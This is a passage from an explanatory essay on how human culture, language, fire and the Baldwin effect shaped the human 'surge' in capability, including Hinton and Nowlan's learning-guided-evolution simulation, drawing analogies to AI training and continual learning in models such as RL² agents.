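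He also points to *mirror neurons*, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about a tenth of the cells in two regions of the monkey cortex, which he takes as a sign that monkeys could already copy a great deal. This is weak evidence, since a cell that responds to an action does not necessarily help the monkey learn it.

Pope replies that the animals' channels were roughly full. A full channel gives every generation the same head start, but knowledge doesn't keep growing. Let g be what selection adds in each generation, K the fixed amount that a full channel carries, and c the new knowledge that culture adds in each generation while its channel still has room. After t generations the totals are

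full channel: gt + K

channel with room: (g + c)t

If g is 1, K is 50 and c is 100, the total after ten generations is 60 with the full channel and 1,010 with the other. After 1,000 generations, the totals are 1,050 and 101,000. The full channel contributes only 50 of the 1,050, while the other makes growth about a hundred times faster.

Kulveit answers that the animals' channels were never full. He thinks animals could pass on much more than they do, but that the drawbacks of the extra learning would outweigh its benefits. Pope's arithmetic holds whether or not the channel is full, because passing on a constant amount gives a fixed advantage. But widening the channel could have started the surge only if the channel was already full. If it had room, something else must have made extra knowledge worth passing on.

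The change that set off the human surge could have been small. Kulveit imagines ancestors who could gain a 50 per cent fitness advantage by casting a spell, which requires repeating one particular string of 128 bits. They could easily pass on a string of that length (16 bytes), but they have not found the right one. He compares this to old telephone wires, which carry far more data once someone plugs a modem into each end. Such a discovery could have an abrupt effect, since nothing improves until somebody makes it.

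Kulveit also warns against inferring the first cause from what people are like now. Selection has had roughly ten thousand generations to fit human brains to a life with culture. Chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves, but that is a result of domestication, not its cause. Similarly, human children may absorb more than young chimpanzees because their ancestors already depended on culture. The other candidates have the same problem, since modern people's talents for language and reasoning could also be results rather than causes.

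In a later exchange, Pope says he was not trying to explain why humans in particular surged. He thinks the surge required a large unused resource, though it may have needed many other conditions too, and that AI training has no unused resource as large. Kulveit asks what now counts as a resource, and whether the energy stored in wood does. Researchers can check whether AI lacks a specific reserve, such as learning that is discarded, but they can hardly check for every kind. Kulveit concludes that nobody understands the human case well enough to dismiss it as evidence about AI. This criticism is fair, but not knowing what triggered the human surge is no reason to expect a similar trigger in AI.

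Another difficulty with the wider channel is that easy copying alone does not make a population more capable, as *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) explains. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 points and working it out takes 3 points' worth of effort, so someone who learns alone gets 7. The first copiers get nearly 10. But as more people copy, more of them copy other copiers, and when conditions change they go on repeating what used to work. Copying spreads until it gives the right answer only 70 per cent of the time, at which point everyone averages 7 points, the same as before anyone copied.

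Boyd and his co-authors describe three solutions. People can copy only when a problem is hard to solve alone, make small improvements to what they copy, or choose the most successful person to copy from. All three require some ability to judge or improve what others pass on, which supports Byrnes's view that transmission without selection and accumulation isn't enough.

### Language and fire

Jacob Cannell, who agrees with Pope that transmission is important, thinks Kulveit's examples lack the crucial ingredient, symbolic language. Without it, he argues, none of these channels can carry much general knowledge. Young beavers get a pond from their parents' dam, but learn nothing from it about the rest of the world. Kulveit doubts that Cannell's claim is literally true, but says that if it is, it helps his case, because language would then be the kind of discovery he has in mind, a code that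 makes existing brains and voices far more useful.

Language gets part of its power from combining words. With about ten choices for each word, a speaker can form 10²⁰ different sentences of 20 words, so people can describe events that nobody has described before. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker adds that know-how is unusually good to trade, because someone can explain how to fish without losing the skill. Language therefore gives people a reason to cooperate as well as a means.

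Researchers disagree about whether language arrived suddenly. *Modeling Coevolution between Language and Memory Capacity during Language Origin* contrasts theories that language came from a drastic mutation or a uniquely human mechanism with theories that it developed gradually from abilities humans share with other animals. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reverses the usual order of cause and effect, arguing that foraging made people depend on shared knowledge, which favoured minds better at sharing it, and that language may be another consequence.

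Kulveit cites apes that learned signs from people as evidence that an ape's brain is already general enough for language. But Pinker points out that the apes needed another species to teach them, whereas humans can develop a language without an existing one to learn from. The signing apes suggest that some capacity for language existed before language did, but they don't suggest that a single lucky invention would have been enough.

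Fire is a different kind of trigger because it supplied energy. Cooked food is easier to digest, which leaves more energy for a large brain. Sterelny follows the anthropologist Richard Wrangham in arguing that cooking transformed the whole human system for eating and digesting, and he stresses that the change in behaviour came first. If so, fire was a cultural discovery that changed human genes, and it didn't need a wider channel beforehand. Fire can't be the whole explanation, because people controlled it for hundreds of thousands of years before they farmed.

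The two triggers suggest different kinds of sudden change in AI. Language models already have human language, but they might gain a way to communicate that suits them better. Kulveit mentions Eric Drexler's proposal that AI models exchange knowledge in a form closer to their own internal workings. The equivalent of fire would be a sudden fall in the cost of computing, which could make existing methods much more productive without anyone improving them.

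### What the lost explorers lacked

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to look for a northern sea route to the Pacific. His two ships carried three years' food and a large library. Ice trapped them near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet Boyd points out in *Culture* that the Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years.

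Boyd, Richerson and Henrich use the disaster to argue that intelligence alone cannot explain how people live in so many places. Franklin's men were as clever as the Inuit and had about two years to learn. They would have needed to know, for example, how to build a warm snow house, carve a lamp that burns seal fat, find seals' breathing holes under the snow, and make a powerful bow from driftwood by lashing sinew to its back. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Inuit how to make skin clothes, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

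This is not a controlled experiment. The expedition's 129 men were hard to feed in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups, and lead from their tinned food may have weakened them. Historians also remember disasters better than quiet successes. Most importantly, the case shows that newcomers cannot quickly replace knowledge that others built up over centuries, but it does not show how those others built it. The Inuit's ancestors may have reasoned their way to each improvement and taught their children the result.

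The case of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland avoids some of these problems, since they already lived in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions. The community lost its kayaks, bows and arrows, and three-pronged fishing spears. People remembered that these things had existed but could not recreate them for about 40 years, until visitors from Baffin Island reintroduced them. The population shrank in the meantime and grew again afterwards. This is better evidence that individuals depend on inherited know-how, though it too reveals little about how much reasoning went into the first kayak.

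### How much cleverness comes from culture

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) attribute human cleverness more to culture, the information that communities share over generations, than to innate brainpower. They reject the idea of the lone inventor, pointing out that different people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection once the necessary ideas were in circulation. They think even the brain's growth over the last two million years served mainly to help our ancestors learn from others. Clarke and Heyes, reviewing Henrich's book on the subject, describe the cultural process he proposes as blind, because good designs emerge without anyone intending them.

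Pinker gives reasoning much more of the credit. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, speed or armour, which they can improve only over many generations. People can think of a new trap or weapon within a lifetime. Pinker describes Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had smoked an armadillo in its burrow but couldn't find it by digging. One of them knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the hole and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They then dug straight down to the animal. Some of their knowledge came from earlier generations, and some they worked out on the spot.

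He thinks causal reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together gradually, each making the others more useful. He sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role, apart from what people ordinarily call history. He also suggests how minds that evolved for foraging could later do science. People reuse ideas about physical things for abstract ones, as when they say an inheritance "went" to someone, and can then reason about a changing quantity much as they would about a moving object. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that abilities extend well beyond the problems that shaped them.

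The two sides disagree most clearly about whether people understand the technologies they use. If people developed a technology by reasoning, some of its users should know why it works, but if they mostly copied what succeeded, they may have no idea. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich report that women in Fiji avoid certain toxic fish during pregnancy but give quite different reasons. After watching an adult open a puzzle box using some pointless steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees skip most of the pointless ones.

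However, people can follow a tradition after its reasons have been forgotten, so a user's ignorance doesn't prove that the inventor was ignorant too. For example, *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that people have to keep treating bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, even though they can't taste the small amounts that do harm over many years. But badly prepared manioc can also make people ill within hours, so somebody could have noticed the danger and experimented with ways to remove it.

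The history of a Greenland kayak keel shows how the two processes can mix, with one hunter reasoning about a problem and others solving it through luck and copying. In 1824 Jens Reimer wanted to fire a gun from his kayak, which kept turning before he could aim. He tried trailing a line, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude versions under the water, where the plates happened to keep the kayaks straight. Over the next 50 years, hunters improved the design in small steps.

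Tests on apes don't settle the argument either. Trained chimpanzees can beat people at recalling the order of numbers that flash briefly on a screen, and do well in a simple game of outguessing an opponent. Collins, in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, relays this as part of the case that humans have no great advantage in raw brainpower, though he has doubts about it. Neither task requires the kind of causal reasoning Pinker has in mind.

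Pinker proposes a genetic test, predicting that selection favoured many genes that specifically affect intelligence, language or social life. Evidence of this would count against theories that rely on one mutation or a simple increase in brain size, but it would not refute Henrich, who also expects selection to have reshaped the brain for life with culture.

Culture may need a minimum of individual ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* reports on simulated learners of varying capacity. Learning from others took hold only at intermediate levels of knowledge, because learners who knew too little gave others nothing reliable to copy, and those who knew enough hardly needed to copy. If something similar applies to AI, steady improvement in individual models could lead to a sudden change once their outputs became worth learning from. If Pinker's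 gradual account is right, the change should be smoother.

### Numbers and self-spreading ideas

More contact between people can help a population improve its skills, just as larger numbers can, but only up to a point. In a very tightly connected population, an early solution can spread so fast that nobody develops a better one. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but nearly vanished after Ford's Model T. A million copies of one AI model might have a similar weakness, because they would tend to try the same things.

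Critics argue that the tools of known foragers vary more with environment than with population size. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the critics have ignored much of the evidence, and that models without the disputed assumptions make similar predictions. The evidence is firmer for recent times. In American records from 1880 to 1940, people with the same surname produced more patents if they lived in counties with more diverse populations. But these people already had writing, schools and patent offices, so we can't tell from their records what started the process.

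Numbers might even explain the surge without any special trigger. One of Pope's readers suggests that technology has advanced roughly in proportion to population, while better technology has supported more people. If A is the level of technology and k is a constant, then

dA/dt = kA²

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100,000 years, the second takes 50,000 and the tenth less than 200. Someone looking back would see a long plateau followed by a sudden rise, although the same rule held throughout. Real growth is less regular and eventually meets limits. The equation also doesn't explain why only humans entered the loop.

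Kulveit prefers the idea that culture became a second evolutionary search. Let R be the average number of new people who pick up an idea from each person who has it. If R is 0.9, an idea with 100 carriers has about 35 after ten rounds of copying. If R is 1.1, it has about 260. A slight improvement in copying could therefore let ideas spread that would otherwise have died out, and the search could then discover things like fire, symbols and trade. On this account, the search could start abruptly, and it would favour whatever people copied, whether or not it helped their genes. The same could happen among AI systems that copied one another's methods. Developers would control each system's training but not which methods spread.

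The spread of habits alone cannot explain the human surge, because other animals also have traditions that last for generations. Some of their habits must therefore be passed on at least as fast as they disappear. Human culture must have differed in how many useful new variants it produced, which brings back the questions about reasoning and language.

### Which causes fit together

Most of the proposed causes are compatible. Language lets people share more ideas, reasoning improves those ideas, and a larger population produces more of them. Even the dispute between Henrich and Pinker is largely about how much each cause contributed. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, which takes Henrich's side, argues that a whole population's fairly weak intelligence, applied over generations, produces designs that no genius could invent alone.

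The timing helps narrow down what caused the latest part of the surge. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, more than 1,600 generations back, and long-separated populations later took up farming independently in several parts of the world. Children from any of these populations can grow up to speak any language and learn any modern trade, so the inherited abilities this requires were probably in place before the populations separated. New genes for reasoning or language are therefore unlikely to have set off the growth of the last 450 generations. The remaining candidates are changes in population size, contact between groups, climate and culture itself. Writing, for instance, let people pass on more knowledge without any change in the brain.

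The earlier rise in the complexity of tools is harder to explain. Larger populations would be a more likely cause if ancient DNA showed that populations grew before their tools became more complex, and that isolated groups with similar brains fell behind. Language or reasoning would be more likely if complex tools appeared soon after a genetic change that affected language, in small groups as well as large ones. But a lack of surviving objects is poor evidence that people lacked an ability. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Hominin cognition*, found that three modern African forager groups would leave little trace of symbolic behaviour or complex technology.

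An experiment could test whether apes lack the capacity for a surge or have only missed a lucky discovery. Researchers have already introduced a skill to chimpanzees by training one member of a group, and could try the same with a simple system of signs. If the chimpanzees taught the signs to their young without human help, and their other skills then kept improving over several generations, Kulveit's idea of a short code would look much more plausible. That result would also suggest that an AI system could have the capacity for a surge long before anything set one off. If the signs died out, or spread without leading to anything new, the chimpanzees probably lacked some capacity, not only the discovery.

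## How learning can guide selection: the Baldwin effect

Kulveit suggests that human children may absorb culture so well because their ancestors already depended on it. This requires that what animals learn affects which genes spread, even though animals can't pass on their learning through their DNA. In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), the psychologist James Mark Baldwin explained how this could happen, and biologists now call the process the *Baldwin effect*. It complicates Pope's claim that selection did not supervise human learning, because it lets selection respond slowly to what earlier generations learned.

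### Baldwin's two stages

Baldwin imagines creatures that hold things with the thumb and fingers on the same side. In difficult circumstances, some of them discover how to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers, and this is so useful that the young who cannot learn it die. In this first stage, learning keeps some of the creatures alive. In the second, genes that make the grip easier to learn become more common, and after enough generations the young may grip this way by instinct.

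Baldwin was responding to a serious objection to natural selection. As *Plasticity-Mediated Persistence in New and Changing Environments* explains, critics doubted that the right chance variations would appear just when the environment changed, and thought selection was too slow to keep up. Baldwin argued that the variations could come late, because learning would keep the species alive until they appeared. The palaeontologist Henry Osborn and the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had the same idea that year, and Baldwin consulted both of them for a short joint statement, *Organic Selection*. He also saw that young animals can pick up skills by imitating their elders. He called this "social heredity" and noted that it preserves some skills that never become innate.

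According to *The Role of the Baldwin Effect in the Evolution of Human Musicality*, the second stage follows the first only if the behaviour is useful, lasts for many generations, and takes a lot of time and effort to learn. If all children could master the grip in an afternoon, a gene that made it easier to learn would hardly affect how many descendants they had.

An early *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin* objected that the ability to learn is itself an inherited variation, so Baldwin had described only ordinary natural selection. The reviewer was right about the mechanism, but learning changes which variations selection favours, and that can greatly change the outcome.

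### How it differs from Lamarck and Waddington

The Baldwin effect superficially resembles the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that parents pass on the changes they acquire during life. In both, descendants inherit abilities that their ancestors had to learn. But in Baldwin's account, a creature that practises its grip for years passes on the same genes as if it had never practised. The population's genes change only because good learners leave more offspring than bad ones.

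Direct inheritance of learning would also be very hard to arrange. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, point out that an animal would have to work backwards from its trained brain, through all the complications of growth and experience, to the genes that would have built it. AI developers can simply copy a trained network's weights, so continuing to train an existing model is close to what Lamarck had in mind. The meta-learning method MAML is closer to Baldwin, since only its improved starting weights carry over to the next round. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) similarly describes brains as the product of two loops that affect each other.

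The biologist Conrad Waddington proposed a related process in 1942, which he later called *genetic assimilation*. It starts with a trait that appears only when something in the environment triggers it. For example, an animal's skin might thicken wherever it is rubbed. If thick skin is useful, selection favours animals whose skin thickens readily, until it thickens without any rubbing. This differs from the Baldwin effect in that it need not involve learning. *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2015) adds a second distinction: assimilation can use genetic variation that the population already has, while Baldwin's original idea required new genes. Not everyone keeps to these distinctions, and *How learning can change the course of evolution* quotes definitions of the Baldwin effect broad enough to cover any influence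 of learning on evolution.

### Twenty connections and one correct setting

Ninety years after Baldwin, Hinton and Nowlan wrote a simulation to find out how large the effect could be. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each present or absent. Only one pattern of connections helps the organism. A network with 19 correct connections is as useless as one with none, so selection cannot approach the answer step by step.

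Without learning, an organism's genes fix every connection at birth. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible patterns, so a random organism has about one chance in a million of having the correct one. A population of 1,000 would produce an organism with the correct pattern about once in 1,000 generations.

To add learning, Hinton and Nowlan gave each gene a third variant, written "?", which leaves the connection to a switch. The organism tries random settings of its switches, up to 1,000 times in its life, and stops if it finds the correct pattern. At the start, a gene has a 25 per cent chance of fixing its connection correctly, a 25 per cent chance of fixing it wrongly, and a 50 per cent chance of leaving it open. A single wrong fixed connection makes success impossible. The chance of having none is

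0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.0032

or about three organisms in the first 1,000. One of these with ten switches faces 1,024 combinations, and has a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one in 1,000 trials. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, assumes ten switches throughout and so expects about two successes in each generation. That is probably too high for the first generation, because organisms without a wrong connection have 13 switches on average. Allowing for this gives about one success every two generations, which is still about 500 times as often as without learning.

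Organisms that succeed sooner have more offspring. If g is the number of trials an organism uses, its fitness is

F = 1 + 19(1,000 − g)/1,000

An organism that is right from birth scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1. The formula turns an all-or-nothing problem into one with degrees of success. Hinton and Nowlan compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

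At first little happens, because successful organisms mostly mate with unsuccessful ones and have offspring with wrong connections. Belew found that once two successful organisms mate, their descendants take over within a few generations. In the version that *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes, the wrong variant disappears by about the twentieth generation.

The learnable variant does not disappear. Houghton reports that it settles at about 45 per cent of genes. In Belew's simulations it fell to about 30 per cent and then hardly changed for the rest of a 500-generation run. The fitness formula explains why:

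| Switches left | Average trials used | Fitness | Gain from fixing one more connection correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 639 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 8 | 251 | 15.2 | 15% |
| 6 | 64 | 18.8 | 3% |
| 4 | 16 | 19.7 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 19.9 | 0.2% |

An organism with only a few switches to set finds the answer almost at once, so it gains little from being born with it. Selection therefore makes the behaviour quick to learn but then does little more to make it innate.

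### Whether the search needed learning

Hinton and Nowlan reported that their population never solved the problem without learning, and for decades many researchers accepted that it could not. Hinton and Nowlan had reasoned that even if a correct organism appeared, mating would break up its set of genes before the set could spread. When Santos and colleagues repeated the simulation without learning, the correct set took over in 14 of 100 runs, within 150 generations. A correct organism has 20 times the basic fitness, and about one in 19 of its offspring keeps the full set. On average, it therefore leaves slightly more than one correct descendant (20/19), which is enough for the set to spread.

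In a still larger population of 100,000 organisms without learning, the correct set took over in an average of 28 generations, about as fast as it does with 1,000 learners. But the learners make up to a million guesses per generation between them. Santos and colleagues conclude that one extra organism is worth about ten guesses, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had suggested that a guess could be almost as helpful as a whole new organism. Learning is still efficient at that rate, since making ten guesses takes an animal much less effort than raising another animal.

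The result also depends on carefully chosen numbers. One thousand trials are about right for searching the 1,024 settings of ten switches. If the network has 30 connections and organisms still get only 1,000 trials, even a very large population of learners needs more than 1,000 generations. So the simulation shows that learning can guide selection even when offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, but it is poor evidence that evolution needed this help.

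Cooperation can guide selection too. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation, putting 1,024 organisms into groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct version. The average organism soon had 16 correct genes, but progress then slowed because groups of such organisms already succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Human groups may have a similar effect, since someone who is bad at making fire can sit beside someone who is good at it.

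### How learning hides genetic differences

Baldwin noticed that learning can also weaken selection for an instinct. If all the young learn the new grip, he wrote, the species can wait indefinitely for the instinct to evolve. He still expected the instinct to have some advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on the differences in fitness that remain after learning.

Suppose that two animals are born with skills of 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and that their number of offspring is proportional to their adult skill. Without learning, the second has 50 per cent more offspring. If learning closes four-fifths of the gap between each animal's skill and perfection, their adult skills rise to 0.88 and 0.92, and the advantage falls to 4.5 per cent. A gene responsible for the difference would take about 23 generations to go from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies without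 learning, and about 207 with it, so learning slows selection about ninefold.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning speeds up selection at first because organisms with nearly correct genes have no advantage without it. Where each small genetic improvement already helps by itself, selection can favor it without learning, and learning mainly reduces the differences in fitness between organisms. Hinton and Nowlan concede that biologists who think real evolution usually proceeds by such small, useful steps should find the Baldwin effect of little interest.

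Mistakes made while learning can restore some of the selection pressure that learning removes. An animal that needs six tries to recognize a poisonous snake may not survive them, even if it would eventually have become good at it. Selection should therefore favour innate knowledge most strongly where learning is dangerous, with more left to experience where mistakes do little harm.

### Learners that inherit their goals

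Hinton and Nowlan's simulation assumes that organisms can recognize the correct pattern when they find it. A real animal needs some signal of success, such as an innate reward. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992; first presented in 1991), natural selection also produces this signal.

Their organisms live in a simulated world with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. Each inherits two small neural networks. One, the action network, chooses its moves and changes as it learns. The other, the evaluation network, scores how good the current situation is, and stays fixed for life. The learning signal is the change in that score:

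r = E(now) − E(before)

An organism becomes more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the score rises afterward, and less likely if it falls. Nobody tells the organisms that food is good, but those whose evaluation networks happen to score food highly learn to find it, survive, and pass on the same evaluation network without the learned habits.

Ackley and Littman reported that learning and evolution together kept populations alive better than either alone. They published no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran each version 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps each.

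| Version | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution alone | 837 |

The combination won again, but it beat learning alone by only 6 per cent. The organisms in the second row inherited nothing from successful parents, so evolved goals can account for little of the benefit. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, which suggests that the runs were too short, or the populations too small, for selection to have much effect. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also had to choose many settings that the original paper left out. The experiment therefore demonstrates well how selection can shape what a learner treats as success, but provides only weak evidence about how much this helps.

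### Milk drinkers and juncos

Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after weaning. Many people whose ancestors kept dairy animals still produce it as adults. *Evolution in a Changing Environment* calls this a classic example of feedback between culture and genes. Once people milked animals, those who could digest milk had an advantage, and as they became more common, dairying became more worthwhile. Biologists call this feedback *gene-culture coevolution*.

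Adult lactase also helps show how fast genes can respond. Farming began only about 450 generations ago, so herders have had at most that long to live off milk. If the variant for adult lactase gave its carriers 5 per cent more offspring, it would need about 190 generations, or 5,100 years, to go from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies. That fits into the time available, but only because the advantage was large and people kept milking animals throughout.

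The lactase example shows that a learned practice can change which genes selection favours, which is the Baldwin effect in its broad sense. It does not show a learned skill becoming innate, because the gene affects digestion and herders' children still have to learn how to milk a cow.

Biologists have found it difficult to observe the whole process in a wild population. One of the better-known candidates is the dark-eyed junco, a North American songbird that established a new population in coastal California. Yeh and Price argued in 2004 that the birds did so partly by adjusting their breeding season to the new conditions, and called their results the first quantitative evidence for Baldwin's claim that such flexibility helps animals cope with novel situations. This is good evidence for the first stage, in which flexible individuals survive. Evidence for the second stage would have to show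 that genes favouring the new breeding season later spread because of it. Santos and colleagues say that the effect as a whole still lacks convincing empirical support more than a century after Baldwin, and they ask for plausible case histories rather than more simulations.

### When culture moves too fast

Language looks like an ideal candidate for the Baldwin effect because it is useful, everyone learns it, and learning it takes years. One proposal is that people who learned their group's grammar faster had more children, so rules that began as conventions gradually became part of the human genome. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* cites Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom's argument that many grammatical principles have to be innate because speakers can understand one another only if they share a standard. It also describes a model by Nowak, Komarova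 and Niyogi in which selection favours learners who consider only a limited range of languages, because a population of such learners can settle on a shared language.

*Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* (Chater, Reali and Christiansen, 2009) tested the idea with simulations in which both genes and language could change. Genes adapted to features of language that stayed the same for a long time, but not to conventions that kept changing, because each convention had disappeared by the time a gene that helped with it began to spread.

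Languages may change too fast for natural selection to spread genes that help people learn them. Suppose a gene makes one kind of word order easier to learn and gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring, and 10 per cent of people have it. After ten generations, 15 per cent have it. If the language then changes so that the gene is equally harmful, the share falls back to 10 per cent after ten more. If the original word order lasts for 200 generations, over 99.9 per cent of people end up with the gene. But 200 generations is about 5,400 years, and English has changed so much in a thousand years, or 37 generations, that most English speakers can't read Old English. Languages in different places also change in different directions, so a gene that helps people in one area may hinder those in a neighbouring area.

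Even a language that doesn't change presents another obstacle. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* notes that communication works only when both sides share the relevant traits. Someone born with a gift for a more expressive grammar gains nothing from it if nobody understands her. The paper uses a model to explore whether flexible learning could overcome this obstacle by letting others acquire the new way of speaking before they have the genes for it.

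*Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* concludes that most of the genetic basis of language is older than language itself, and that languages evolved to fit human brains instead of the reverse. This is convincing for arbitrary conventions, such as whether the verb comes before the object, but less so for abilities that help with any language, such as remembering thousands of words or hearing small differences between sounds. These abilities stay useful when conventions change, so selection could have favoured them for as long as people have talked. Cultural change may even strengthen selection for general learning ability, since people who can learn any convention lose nothing when one is replaced.

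The same distinction applies to culture as a whole. Selection has had thousands of generations to adapt human brains and bodies to the steadier parts of culture, such as fire, cooked food and the need to learn from others, but not to algebra, money or rocket engineering.

### Whether this amounts to supervision

Through the Baldwin effect, selection sometimes responded to what people learned. Over long periods, it probably changed how easily they learned useful things, and perhaps what they found rewarding. But it did not supervise their learning, because it could change only later generations.

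The feedback from learning to the genes was also very limited. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism may try hundreds of combinations of switch settings, but only the number of trials it takes affects the next generation's genes. The correct settings it finds are lost when it dies. This supports Pope's description of evolution as wasting most of what its learners discovered, though it wasted slightly less than he implies.

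In the simulation, organisms stop searching when they find the pattern that increases their fitness, so succeeding by their own standards always increases their fitness. This leaves out the case that matters most for motives, in which an organism succeeds by its own standards but lowers its fitness. People can do this by using contraception, and selection can reduce that mismatch only by changing what people want.

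Cannell's readers expect selection to do this by favouring people who want large families. It could, but the contraceptive pill has existed for only about two and a half generations. If 10 per cent of people had a gene for this desire when the pill arrived, and it gave them 5 per cent more children in modern conditions, about 11 per cent would have it now. The gene would take more than a hundred generations to become nearly universal, and the desire would have to keep leading to more children throughout that time. Dairying lasted long enough for people to adapt to it genetically, but the jobs, schools and medicines that affect family size today have all changed greatly within the last three generations.

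## Whether AI models keep what they learn after training

In 2023 Kulveit proposed a simple check on Pope's claim that modern AI wastes little of what it learns. A user explains a new idea to GPT-4, then asks about it in a new conversation. GPT-4 will have lost the idea, whereas a person would probably remember it. By 2026 some AI systems could carry information from one conversation to the next, but remembering a fact is different from getting better at a task.

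Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Three tests help decide whether a trained model has it: whether the model improves through experience, whether the improvement lasts, and whether later improvement can build on it. A child learning to talk passes all three, while a diary passes only the second because it keeps what someone writes without getting better at anything.

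Whether an AI system keeps what it learns after training depends on where it stores it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three places: the current input, an external store such as a file of notes, and the weights.

| Where the learning goes | Does the system improve? | Does the improvement last? | Can later improvement build on it? |
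|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | Yes, within limits that researchers dispute | Until the conversation or task ends | Only until then |
| Notes and saved memories | Yes, if it saves useful lessons and finds them again | Until someone deletes or replaces them | In principle, though mistakes can accumulate too |
| Weights | Yes, given suitable data | Until later training overwrites it | In principle, if new learning doesn't erase the old |

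### An outer loop that trains a learner

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave a clear early example of an outer loop producing an inner learner. They used a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. At every step the network updates this state:

h ← f(h, s, a, r, d; θ)

Here h is the hidden state, s is what the agent observes, a is its last action, r is the reward for that action, d marks the end of an attempt, and θ is the weights. The inner loop changes h while the agent works on a task. The outer loop changes θ to increase the total reward over several attempts at the same task, so it favours networks that use the first attempt to find out what will help in the next.

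In one experiment, an agent had two attempts to find a target in each maze. The researchers trained it on 1,000 mazes and tested it on 1,000 new ones. In small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. The agent learned about each maze through its hidden state alone. It could not carry that learning into the next maze because the software was designed to clear the hidden state before each new one.

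The agent also did badly on the third test. When Duan and colleagues allowed five attempts, the average rose to 42.6 steps on the third attempt and 43.9 on the fifth. Training had never included more than two attempts, so it had never rewarded the agent for improving after the second. Even on the second attempt, the agent sometimes forgot where the target was.

The outer loop also limited how well the agent learned. In another task, the agent chose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With ten machines and 100 pulls, it won an average of 83.5 times, about the same as a leading method designed by people. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for that method. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the better method, it caught up, which shows that the network was capable of a better way of learning than reinforcement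 learning had found.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a similar approach and stresses that the learning procedure inside the network can differ starkly from the one that trained it. Developers may therefore understand gradient descent well without knowing how their model will learn from experience. This is a small example of an outer loop discovering a learning method nobody wrote, which Byrnes considers an unlikely route to AGI. But mazes and slot machines are very simple tasks, and the agent had trained on thousands of similar problems.

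### How much a model can learn from its input

Unlike the network in RL², most language models produce each token by passing information about the text so far through a fixed series of layers, each using the results of the layers below. New text can change those results, which makes in-context learning possible, but this may not be enough to master a whole new subject.

In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines training a model on text stripped of all linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices (grids of numbers). The model then receives several textbooks on the subject as input. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

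Byrnes's reason is that the ideas depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for instance, without first understanding how to multiply a matrix by a vector. The model's number of layers limits how many such steps it can take before producing its next token. It can write down its reasoning, but he thinks its notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. A student would also struggle at first, but her brain would change over several weeks, and her notes would begin to make sense.

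A commenter replies that when a model writes out its reasoning, its first layers can use the results of its last layers. A model might explain matrices to itself in a way that its early layers could use quickly, and reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this. However, AI research may need few ideas as unfamiliar as linear algebra would be to this imaginary model, the commenter adds, because much of the necessary mathematics already exists.

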